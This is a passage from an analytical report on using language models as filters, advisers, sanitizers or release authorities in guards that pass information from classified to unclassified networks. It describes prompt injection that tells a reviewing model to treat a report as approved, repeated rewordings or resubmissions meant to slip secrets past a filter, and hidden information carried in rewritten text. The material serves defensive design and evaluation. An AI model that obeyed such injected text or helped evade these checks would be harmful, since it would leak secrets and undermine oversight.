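The last rule could catch the six records that together reveal the brigade's route, but the guard would need to store earlier records to apply it. People who write rules one field at a time could easily overlook this rule.

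Ordinary software can test much of such a draft. The four fields that cross the guard allow 480,000 valid records, so a program that checks 1,000 records a second can try them all in eight minutes. If another team has written its own rules from the same guide, the program can list every record for which the two sets give different results, and people can settle those cases.

Such tests would not reveal an oversight the testers share, such as letting the guard release the bridge's reopening time. One bad rule also does more damage than one bad verdict. At a guard that handles 10,000 bridge records a day, a rule that wrongly releases one record in a thousand would leak ten a day until somebody corrected it. Investigators can still find every record the rule affected, because it is written down and does not change from one record to the next.

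Classification guides are also vague. They "rely on people's ability" to apply a general statement to a particular case, according to Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*. David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization, said in 2024 that guides tend to state what needs protection without explaining why. He thought language models might help supply the reasons, and got some plausible ones about satellites from a chatbot. Such reasons are useful in a draft, but the officials responsible for the information still have to confirm them.

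### Prompt injection

A model in any of the other four roles has to read the items that people want to release. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which text inside an item works as an instruction to the model. Suppose a hostile program adds a line to the bridge report telling the reviewing model to treat the report as already approved. A word filter would process that line like any other text, but a language model may obey it.

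Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, traces the weakness to the fact that a model receives the operator's instructions and the document it is supposed to judge as one stream of tokens (word fragments). Nothing in the model's design separates the two, so an instruction to ignore commands in the document is just more text, and later text can override it.

A sender with no hostile intent could also submit such a line. A contractor's email might contain one, and an officer who replied with the original message quoted below would send it back to the guard. Converting every item to plain visible text before the model reads it helps a little, because a reviewer can then see all of the model's input.

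Shkolnikov's defense combines ordinary code with extra steps for the model:

1. The system gives each input a level of trust based on where it came from, regardless of what it says.
2. Ordinary code takes the task from the most trusted input and decides whether any action may follow.
3. The model rewrites each less trusted input as plain statements of fact, without commands.
4. The system wraps each input in markers that contain an unguessable code, and tells the model how far to trust each one.
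5. The model performs the task.

With this defense, Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, withstood 94 percent of the attacks in Shkolnikov's held-out test set, up from 27 percent. It withstood 87 percent when attackers adapted to the defense. The quality of its ordinary answers fell by about 4 percent.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try to get past a guard more than once. If each attempt independently had a 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five worked would be about 50 percent (1 − 0.87⁵). Real attempts are not independent, and a guard could suspend a sender after two or three suspicious items.

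The third step also works poorly at a guard. It removes commands and anything irrelevant to the task, which helps when a model is answering a question. At a guard, the model might drop the clause about the armored brigade as irrelevant and judge only a harmless summary, while the guard releases the original, which still contains the clause.

The ordinary code offers a stronger guarantee. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot change the task or authorize an action, however badly the model behaves. Under the proof's rules, any output has the trust level of its least trusted input. A verdict on the officer's report would therefore be no more trustworthy than the report, and could not authorize its release. A guard could still block the report based on the verdict, because release would depend on other checks.

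A language model may not process all of a long document. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial filters for AI systems with very long texts, because many such filters process only the first few thousand tokens. A guard should block any item that is too long for its model to process in full.

### An extra filter that can only block

A guard can keep all its existing checks and add a language model that can block items those checks would release but cannot release items they would block. A wrong verdict or a successful prompt injection therefore cannot release anything that would have stayed on the high side before. At worst, the model catches nothing the existing checks miss and blocks some harmless items.

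A good language model could catch secrets that word lists cannot. It might detect that the sentence about the armored brigade reveals a planned movement, or that 400 extra breakfasts and a reopened hangar suggest new arrivals at the air base. It could also compare a bridge record with earlier ones, if the site accepts the risk of storing them together.

This guarantee fails if the site relaxes another check because the model is there. A commander who removes the human reviewer gives the model part of the reviewer's authority, even though the diagram of the guard still shows a filter that can only block. The guarantee also fails if the model's software can alter the item. A later program should confirm that the item has not changed since it entered the model, which is easy to do by checking the officer's digital signature.

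False blocks limit how useful the filter can be. Suppose a model checks the items passed by the guard that handles 10,000 items a day and misses one of the ten secret ones. If the model catches 70 percent of the secrets that reach it and wrongly stops 5 percent of the harmless items, it would catch about seven extra secrets every ten days and stop 495 more harmless items every day, or roughly 700 for each secret caught. If it wrongly stopped only 0.1 percent, it would stop about 14 harmless items for each secret caught, which a small staff could handle. The secrets that get past the other filters are probably harder to detect than average, so the model may catch fewer than 70 percent of them.

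Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, propose that no filter can reduce misses without making something else worse, such as false blocks or delay. That fairly describes making one model stricter or looser, but a better model can reduce both misses and false blocks. Delay is a real drawback, though. They report that filters built on language models are typically five to ten times slower than simpler classifiers. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a bridge report, but it could for a missile warning.

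Like a human reviewer, the model also needs information about what is secret. Without the movement order, it might pass the officer's sentence. But giving the model such orders creates another place from which they can leak. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports an industry warning that an AI system that searches classified documents may retrieve one that its user is not cleared to see.

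If the filter has information about a program that the officer is not cleared for, the officer can infer from a block that the report touched on something sensitive. An undated blog post hosted by Canisius, an American university, describes a similar problem with using a Top Secret model to check the answers of a Secret one, because the verdicts would carry Top Secret information to the lower system. A guard can reduce this leak by sending blocked items to a cleared reviewer and giving the author no reason. An insider could also use detailed reasons to find wording that passes.

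### An adviser to a human reviewer

As an adviser, the model processes the item first and flags passages for the reviewer. It might highlight a clause about a brigade and cite the rule in the classification guide that seems to apply. The reviewer checks the passage and decides whether to release the item. This could be a great help on a long report, because people's attention wanders and a model can examine page 90 as carefully as page 1.

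Software that checks documents before they reach a guard is older than language models. CSIAC, a Pentagon information center, describes a tool called SAWES that works upstream of the ISSE guard and shows authors what the automatic filters flag, so they can correct their work before submitting it. The Army has asked companies about AI that would make "initial declassification determinations" from official guides, according to a notice on BidNet Direct.

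In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (2023), Stites, Howell and Baxley tested how automated classification advice affects expert reviewers. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their participants were derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare documents with a guide and decide how to mark them.

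In the first experiment, 14 reviewers each read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about one weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one that the experimenters had written, and a quarter with none. Some suggestions imitated a machine-learning tool and gave a score, a list of telling terms and highlights in the text. Others imitated a rule-based tool and showed which rules in the classification guide applied.

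Reviewers were better at telling classified from unclassified text when the machine-learning tool's suggestions were correct, and worse when they were wrong. The clearest danger was a wrong suggestion of "Unclassified" shown with the tool's terms and highlights. Reviewers who saw this detected 25 percent less classified text than they did without a suggestion. Sandia withheld the scores for security reasons, but if reviewers normally caught 80 of 100 classified excerpts, a 25 percent drop would mean they caught 60.

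When the rule-based tool wrongly suggested "Unclassified", it showed no rules or highlights, and the researchers found no significant drop. They concluded that reviewers follow a wrong suggestion more readily when it includes more information. That may well be right, but the two conditions also imitated different tools. Each reviewer saw only about two classified excerpts in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

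When a tool marked an unclassified excerpt as classified, reviewers who overruled it took longer than they did without a suggestion, presumably because they reread the excerpt to make sure.

The second experiment was closer to real work. Seven reviewers read full documents of up to 113 pages, with an interactive classification guide beside the text. The experiment used only the rule-based tool, and reviewers saw the errors it actually made.

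| Suggestion on a classified document | Change in reviewers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +100% | +43% to +157% |
| Wrong | +14% | −85% to +113% |

Correct suggestions doubled the reviewers' accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42 percent. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but the uncertainty interval was too wide to rule out serious harm. Correct and wrong suggestions also appeared on different documents, so some of the difference in their effects may reflect how hard each document was.

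Reviewers who accepted a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. A site that asked for a second opinion only when its reviewer felt unsure would therefore tend to miss these errors.

Stites and colleagues caution that their reviewers had never used the tools before and could not consult colleagues, as they normally would. Neither tool was described as a language model. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and the experiments do not show whether such an argument would persuade reviewers more than highlighted terms do or give them more to find fault with.

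An adviser that makes mistakes can still be worth having. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of secrets alone, 95 percent with a correct suggestion and 60 percent with a wrong one. If the adviser is right about 90 percent of the secrets, the reviewers will catch

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

With these invented figures, the adviser helps as long as it is right about more than 57 percent of the secrets. But this assumes the secrets arrive by accident. An insider who has learned what the adviser misses, or who uses prompt injection, can make sure it is wrong about the one item that matters. The reviewer's chance of catching that item is then 60 percent, lower than with no adviser. A prompt injection could produce the worst condition in the first experiment, a wrong "Unclassified" with reasons attached.

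A site could limit this by having the reviewer record a decision before seeing the model's, with a second person settling any disagreement, but it would lose much of the time saved. It could instead let the model raise concerns but never declare an item safe, although reviewers would probably come to treat the absence of a concern as approval. Stites and colleagues note that people tend to miss things that seldom occur, so a more accurate model may leave reviewers less able to spot its remaining mistakes.

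### A sanitizer that rewrites text

A sanitizer writes a new version of the officer's report for the low side, rather than only judging the original. If the report says the bridge is closing because an armored brigade will cross on Thursday night, a good model would write only that the bridge will be closed on Thursday night. The contractor learns what the drivers need to know, and nobody has to send the report back to an officer who may have gone off duty. No ordinary filter can rewrite free text this way.

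A language model that rewrites text before release resembles a guard that rebuilds a file from its permitted parts. The guard can follow a schema that defines which parts of a bridge record may cross, but there is no comparable schema for the meaning of a sentence.

Text rewritten by a language model may still reveal the secret, because models are good at preserving meaning when they rephrase. A model told to remove military details might write that "a large convoy" needs the bridge on Thursday night, which tells anyone watching the road when to look.

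A word filter placed after the model may make the problem harder to notice. If the model replaced the code name HERON with "the new arrivals", the filter would find nothing, although it would have stopped the original. The guard should also run the filter on the original and hold the item if the original matches. This would hold some reports that the model had sanitized correctly, so a person would have to compare the two versions.

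The model may also introduce mistakes. It could change "until Friday" to "on Friday", leading a contractor to send trucks to a closed bridge. It could also add a likely reason for the closure that the officer never gave, which would reveal the real reason if the guess were correct. The Canisius post describes how a chatbot, given articles about two imaginary creatures, drew a conclusion about them that was in neither article. Access to secrets such as the movement order would help a sanitizer judge what to remove, but it could also combine facts from the order and the report in the same way and send the result to the low side.

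Rewritten text can carry hidden information too. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026), a study of private communication, describes a method that uses language models to rewrite a text as if it were about another subject and later restore the original. A harmless topic and natural prose are therefore weak evidence that a rewritten message contains nothing hidden. This matters most if an attacker has tampered with the sanitizer or can steer it through the text it reads.

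Any rewriting also breaks the author's digital signature. If the guard signs the new version, the signature shows only that the sanitizer produced it. No person has deliberately released those words unless the officer or a reviewer reads and signs the new version.

Tests of such systems have to measure both the confidential text they miss and the harmless text they remove. *RedactBench*, by Sudheer, Gonzalez and Singh, proposes doing this with artificial documents, including military ones, that mix confidential passages with passages that should be kept. The confidential information is known from the start, which avoids arguments over the right answer. Secrets that depend on facts outside the document are harder to imitate.

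A site can avoid many of these problems by allowing the model only to delete whole sentences, while an ordinary program checks that every remaining sentence matches the original exactly. With a four-sentence report, the model has 2⁴, or 16, possible outputs, so its choices can convey at most 4 bits of hidden information. A free rewrite of 200 characters could carry up to about 950 bits. The remaining sentences could still contain secrets, and deleting the sentence about the brigade would also remove the time of the closure.

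The model could instead fill in a bridge record with the bridge number, dates and weight limit from the report, and the guard would check these against its schema as it does for any other record. A wrong date could still get through, and the permitted fields could together reveal a secret, but the record would have no field where the model could write about convoys. Where the contractor needs only a few facts, this looks like the best use of a model that changes content.

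### The sole authority for release

The main arguments for letting a model decide alone are speed and human weaknesses. Suppose engineers find a crack in a bridge at three in the morning, when no reviewer is on duty and a contractor's trucks are an hour away. Holding the warning until a reviewer arrives could kill someone. According to the Pentagon memo on ACME, incorrect classification traps "vital data in stovepipes", and Wallin told Lawrence that most information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying.

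A model might also make fewer mistakes than the person it replaced. At a guard that receives ten secret items a day, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of them would miss 365 a year, while a model that caught 99 percent would miss about 36. No public test shows a model performing that well on current secrets at a tolerable rate of false blocks, but classified tests could show this.

Copies of a model are more likely than human reviewers to share blind spots, which averages do not show. Two reviewers with different backgrounds will often miss different things, and an insider cannot be sure who will be on duty. If fifty guards use the same model, a report that slips past one will probably slip past all of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent that depending on a single AI model had been a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.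 Shared blind spots would be another reason not to depend on one model at the guards. A guard's check would also add little if it used the same model that had helped an officer choose the label "Unclassified".

Prompt injection is most dangerous in this role because one successful attempt releases the item. Keeping the word lists and format checks would limit what an attacker could send, but the sentence about the armored brigade would still pass them. New Zealand's rule that a trusted person must authorize every export would forbid this arrangement. Under American rules, a site would have to persuade the authorities that the model could work without a reviewer.

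The least risky place to try a language model would be a connection where a miss does limited harm, such as one between two Secret networks whose users all hold clearances. A miss there would let an allied officer see something marked for Americans only. That could still be serious, and Wallin worries that adversaries might obtain shared information through an ally with weaker security.

A site can also end up with this arrangement without choosing it. A reviewer who has a long queue and has seen the adviser be right many times may start to approve whatever it approves. The log will still record a human decision for each item. To check whether the reviewer still catches the adviser's mistakes, the site could plant harmless test items that the adviser wrongly marks as safe to release, and count how many the reviewer stops.

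## Whether a language model could pass a guard's tests

A language model installed in a guard would need a laboratory assessment, like any other new filter. The NSA and allied agencies appear to have made no public statement on whether a filter that learned its behavior from data can meet Raise the Bar. The model can still be compared with the filters that guards already use, based on the published principles and testing rules.

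| Requirement | Word list or format check | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked, non-bypassable | The pipeline ensures both | The pipeline ensures both |
| Redundant, independent | Separate code, and ideally separate rules | Models from different companies share many errors |
| Specified behavior | Testers can check it against the list or schema | Nobody can fully specify "contains nothing classified" |
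| Repeatable output | Normal | Needs special software and fixed hardware |
| Evidence from testing | Shows whether the filter follows its rules | Needs a very large set of classified items, and fails against an adversary |
| Re-testing after a change | Engineers can usually work out what an edit affects | Any change can alter any verdict |

The first two rows come from the published Raise the Bar principles. The others follow from how laboratories test a guard against its ruleset and from the rules on changing an approved guard.

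### What the pipeline can guarantee

An assured pipeline like the Mail Guard's can ensure that a model is always invoked and cannot be bypassed, because the pipeline's guarantees do not depend on what the filters decide.

The pipeline also has to give the model the whole item. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that checks manufacturers' documents against regulators' guidance. A search step picks the six passages that best match each point of the guidance, and the model processes only those. That is a sensible way to find evidence that a device meets a requirement, but a guard built this way would release the rest of the document unexamined.

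A model sometimes gives no usable answer. In one of Suzuki's tests, a commercial model hit its output limit before finishing its answer in 53 of 1,400 requests. A guard that released everything except items marked "block" would have released all 53. A guard should therefore treat a missing verdict as a block, just as it does a crashed filter.

### Two models, many of the same mistakes

Forcepoint's vendor brochure *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets redundancy and independence to mean two independent filters for each type of data. A site might therefore install language models from two different companies.

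The two models would not meet NIST's requirement for separate code and libraries if the same open-source program, such as the widely used vLLM, ran both. Even models with no code in common can miss the same secrets, for instance because they were trained on much the same public text.

Suppose each model misses 30 percent of the secrets that reach it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they fail on exactly the same items, they both miss 30 percent, and the second model adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the cases in between:

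joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With both rates at 30 percent, the formula reduces to 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

No public study appears to have measured ρ on classified text, so a realistic value has to come from other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time, close to the 30 percent in the example.

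| Correlation between misses | Secrets that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 12% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average pair) | 17% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 22% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% |

With an average pair, the guard would miss nearly twice as many secrets as the independence calculation predicts. People disagree about many of Kohli's sentences, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so the correlation may be lower where the answers are clearer. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge plain true or false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25, which would mean joint misses of about 14 percent.

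Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared misses in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, who used simple classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a laboratory would do better to measure how often each candidate pair accepts the same false claims than to choose models by their makers.

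Making the models more accurate would help more than making their errors less correlated. At Kohli's average correlation, halving both miss rates to 15 percent would cut joint misses from 17 to 7 percent, while halving the correlation instead would cut them only to 13 percent. However, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

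Adding more models has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about two independent votes. Human annotators were worth 5.8 on the same measure, which suggests that a person would be a more independent second check than another model.

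Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The true figure may be lower, because a mistake in the official answers would make every model look wrong. But Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models fail together, so a laboratory would have to count those cases directly.

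Most research on combining models has them vote, which is the wrong rule for a guard. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A guard that blocks an item whenever any filter flags it would benefit from that one correct model, but it would also block more harmless items. If each of 15 models wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless items, and these errors were independent, the guard would block 54 percent of them.

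### No complete specification

Testers can check a dirty-word filter by putting each listed term in the body, a footnote and a spreadsheet cell, in every permitted encoding, and confirming that the filter stops it. If the filter passes, they also know how it will handle new messages.

The equivalent instruction to a language model is "block anything that contains classified information", and no document states in full what that covers. Even for a single rule, such as one that classifies any link between a road closure and a combat unit's movement as Secret, testers could write a thousand sentences that make the link and a thousand that don't, but they could not list every way of making it. A disputed verdict might come from an error by the model, an error by the tester, or a gap in the classification guide.

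Testers can still specify parts of the behavior. They could require that adding a secret sentence to a blocked report never makes the model approve it. They could also ask whether a report reveals a troop movement and, separately, whether it reveals none. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and testers can tell this without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to find errors that two models shared. Depending on the dataset, contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The models were consistent about the rest, and no check of this kind can detect consistent errors.

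A model that has had special training may not follow even a clear written rule. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, then changed the instruction and asked whether the user was French. The models still answered yes to the cyberattack requests, although they had answered the new question correctly before the training. A guard's model trained on last year's rules might likewise keep applying them after the site changes its instructions. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem, but a laboratory would have to check that it had worked for the guard's model.

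### The same verdict every time

Laboratory tests of a filter are of little use if it may later give a different verdict on the same item. Suzuki tested 14 commercial deployments (each a single model accessed through one company's service). Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days, with settings meant to keep its answers constant where the service accepted them. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request between "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". GPT-6 Luna, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service, changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts stayed the same throughout the first day, but one or two differed the next day, so a one-day test would have missed the change.

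Inconsistent verdicts on the same report would be a security weakness as well as a nuisance. If a model blocks a particular report nine times out of ten, a hostile program that submits it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting it through (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. Even a tiny difference in the result can change which word the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. The verdict on the officer's report could therefore depend on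 how busy the server was.

The remedy is "batch-invariant" software, which always adds numbers in the same order. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested it on 55 cases that were already prone to change. The verdict changed in 22 of them with ordinary software and in none with batch-invariant software. Suzuki ran Gemma 4, a model whose files anyone can download, on one computer with batch-invariant software, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical to the last character.

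Batch-invariant software makes a model slower. Suzuki's test with eight senders at once took 18 percent longer, and *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent loss of speed on a server where only one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps batches at a fixed size and ran 15 to 324 percent faster than batch-invariant software. A guard that handles 10,000 items a day receives one about every nine seconds, so it could probably use any of these methods or process one item at a time.

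A language model's output can be repeatable without being predictable. An engineer can read a word list and work out what it will do with a new message, but the only way to find out what a language model will do is to run it. A repeatable model also makes the same mistakes each time, so an insider who finds a wording that passes can use it again.

Drug regulators have said more publicly about this question than the agencies responsible for guards have. According to Suzuki, a consultation draft of European Union rules on drug manufacturing would allow only models with repeatable output and would exclude language models from critical uses. The drafting group has since discussed allowing language models where the risk is acceptable.

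### What 30,000 successful tests would show

Without a complete specification, testers can instead evaluate the model statistically, by giving it a large sample of classified items and counting how many it would release.

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the model stops all n items in the test. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

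(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Suzuki found that some deployments changed no verdicts on 70 requests in a day, but that only shows that the true share of changed verdicts is probably below 4.2 percent. To show that a model misses fewer than one secret in 10,000, a laboratory would need to test it on about 30,000 classified items without a miss. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

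A miss rate of one in 10,000 is a demanding target, since a guard that receives ten secret items a day could miss only one in nearly three years. A site willing to accept a miss every ten days would need a rate of one in 100, which takes only 300 items to demonstrate. The best classifier in the published tests on leaked cables missed 6.5 percent of the sensitive ones, a rate at which a model would miss about 1,950 of 30,000. Human reviewers would probably fail the stricter test too, though there is no public evidence that anyone has given it to them.

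Assembling the 30,000 items would also take 2,500 hours of expert time if each one took five minutes to confirm, and the finished collection would be very valuable to a spy.

The calculation assumes that the test items are independent and resemble the guard's future traffic. If the items came from 50 military operations, with 600 messages about each, they would be much weaker evidence than 30,000 unrelated messages, because a model that understood one message about an operation would probably understand the rest. The next operation may also involve places, units and cover stories that were in none of the tests. The Canadian classifiers, for example, did little better than guessing on a new country.

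A guard's miss rate is an average over ordinary traffic, so it may not hold when a hostile program on the high side chooses what to send. Even if the true rate is one in 10,000, the program may be able to reword a secret in many ways, each with that chance of passing. After 30,000 attempts, it would have a 95 percent chance of getting the secret through at least once. This is the same calculation the testers used to arrive at their confidence level.

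A guard should detect thousands of rejected messages and cut off the sender. An attacker who has a copy of the model can avoid this by testing rewordings privately and sending only one that works. Open-weight models are the easiest for an agency to run itself with repeatable output, but an attacker can download them too. An agency could train its copy further and keep the result secret, but that may not be enough. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites research on more than 1,400 attack prompts, many of which worked on several models. One crafted message may therefore also defeat both filters in a redundant pair, even if their ordinary errors are only weakly correlated.

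An insider can also easily evade a word list, but the evasions that work are well known. The 19-bit limit on a bridge record holds however skilled the sender is, while a statistical test of a language model gives no comparable limit. The lack of one matters because guards are used where someone is trying to get through. Digital Watch reports that Britain's new cross-domain guidance is specifically for organizations that expect a targeted attack.

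### Re-testing after every change

Owl Cyber Defense says laboratory testing takes six to nine months, and AI companies replace their models faster than that. Chen's study in June 2026 included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among the leading models. By October, Suzuki was testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A model that entered the laboratory in June could have been out of date before testing finished. When a vendor changes an approved guard, the laboratory may need to test only the change, but replacing the model could change any of the guard's verdicts.

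DoD's department-wide *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) says that AI systems still need assessment and authorization like any other system, though it acknowledges that they may change continually while in use, as staff update the training data or add new models. A guard's approval covers one exact configuration, so a guard that changed continually would always be outside its approval.

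The software and hardware beneath the model will change even if the model never does. One of the guard's regular security patches could change the model's verdicts if it affects the program that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that one model's vulnerability to hostile prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points depending only on which program ran it. When Suzuki moved the otherwise repeatable system to a different type of graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical requests. CoRun's guarantee explicitly excludes changes of hardware, low-level software and number format.

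Repeatable output makes such changes easier to examine. The laboratory can keep its test items, run them again after a patch and list every changed verdict, knowing the patch caused each difference. At five seconds an item, a set of 30,000 would take less than two days. If verdicts changed as often as in Suzuki's hardware test, experts would have about 1,400 to review, starting with those that went from "block" to "release". Far fewer might change on a simpler yes-or-no task.

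Test items also become less useful once a vendor has adjusted a model to fix its failures on them, because a good score on those items is then weak evidence of how the model would handle others. The laboratory would need fresh classified items for each serious revision, or would have to withhold the details of the failures from the vendor.

### Freezing, isolating or restricting the model

A site could freeze the model by keeping its own copy and refusing upgrades. This is easy with an open-weight model, because the file stays the same, whereas companies retire their hosted models at a few months' notice. Suzuki recommends archiving the model with its drivers and supporting software. Freezing stops the cycle of new releases, though the surrounding software still needs patches. A frozen model also has no information about later operations unless the site supplies it. Adding a new classification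 guide to the model's instructions leaves the file untouched but could change any verdict, so it should count as a change to the guard.

In 2012, Heckman and colleagues proposed testing the stages of a guard as separate components. Testing a language model this way would limit how much a laboratory has to re-examine and limit the damage from a bad model, but it wouldn't help the laboratory decide whether the model is good enough.

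A model is much easier to test if it can only block items. Without the model, the guard would have released any item the model misses, so the laboratory no longer needs to prove a very low miss rate. It needs to show that the pipeline prevents the model from releasing or changing anything, and that false blocks are tolerable. False blocks can be measured with harmless items, which are much easier to collect than classified ones. If a model blocked none of 3,000 harmless items, its false-block rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. An attacker could still provoke false blocks to disrupt traffic, but that would not leak secrets.

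A site that accepts this argument cannot also count the model as one of its two redundant filters. If the guard's approval depends on the model catching what another filter misses, the miss rate, the shared errors and the 30,000 items all matter again.

### Filters that AI writes and a proof checker verifies

AI could instead write ordinary filters, along with mathematical proofs that they work, before the guard goes into use. A proof checker, which is a comparatively small program, would then verify each step of the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

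Take the bridge record, which contains a unit name that the contractor must not see. Write f(r, u) for the filter's output when u is the unit name and r is everything else in the record. Two useful theorems would be:

- For every possible input, the filter outputs either nothing or one of the 480,000 valid records.
- For every r and any two unit names u and u′, f(r, u) = f(r, u′).

The second theorem means that changing the unit's name never changes the output, so the output carries no information about the unit. Testers could try millions of records without establishing this, because a hostile program might use an unusual input they left out. A proof covers every input, including those an adversary designs. A similar theorem for a word filter could state that no released text contains a listed term after the text has been put in standard form.

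Cost was the main obstacle to such proofs for the ACCAT Guard. Heckman and colleagues describe how the A1 rating later required a formal specification of the system and a mapping from it to the code. Few products achieved that rating. If AI does most of this work, a site could afford a new proof each time it changes a filter. When the trucking contractor asks for a reopening time, the AI would revise the filter and its proof, and the checker would verify both again. A laboratory would still have to test the installed guard, and no public information indicates whether the NSA would accept a checked proof in place of some tests.

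People must also check that the theorems are as strong as the site needs, because an AI could prove something slightly weaker. The second theorem covers the content of the output but not its timing. If the filter took longer over records from one unit, an observer on the low side might be able to tell those records from others. A1 evaluations required a formal search for indirect routes of this kind.

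A proof also takes the site's rules as given, so it would not show that an exact reopening time gives away the brigade's speed. An AI system might raise that concern while drafting the rules. There is no theorem to prove about the officer's sentence on the armored brigade, because nobody can write a formula that identifies every sentence that reveals a secret.
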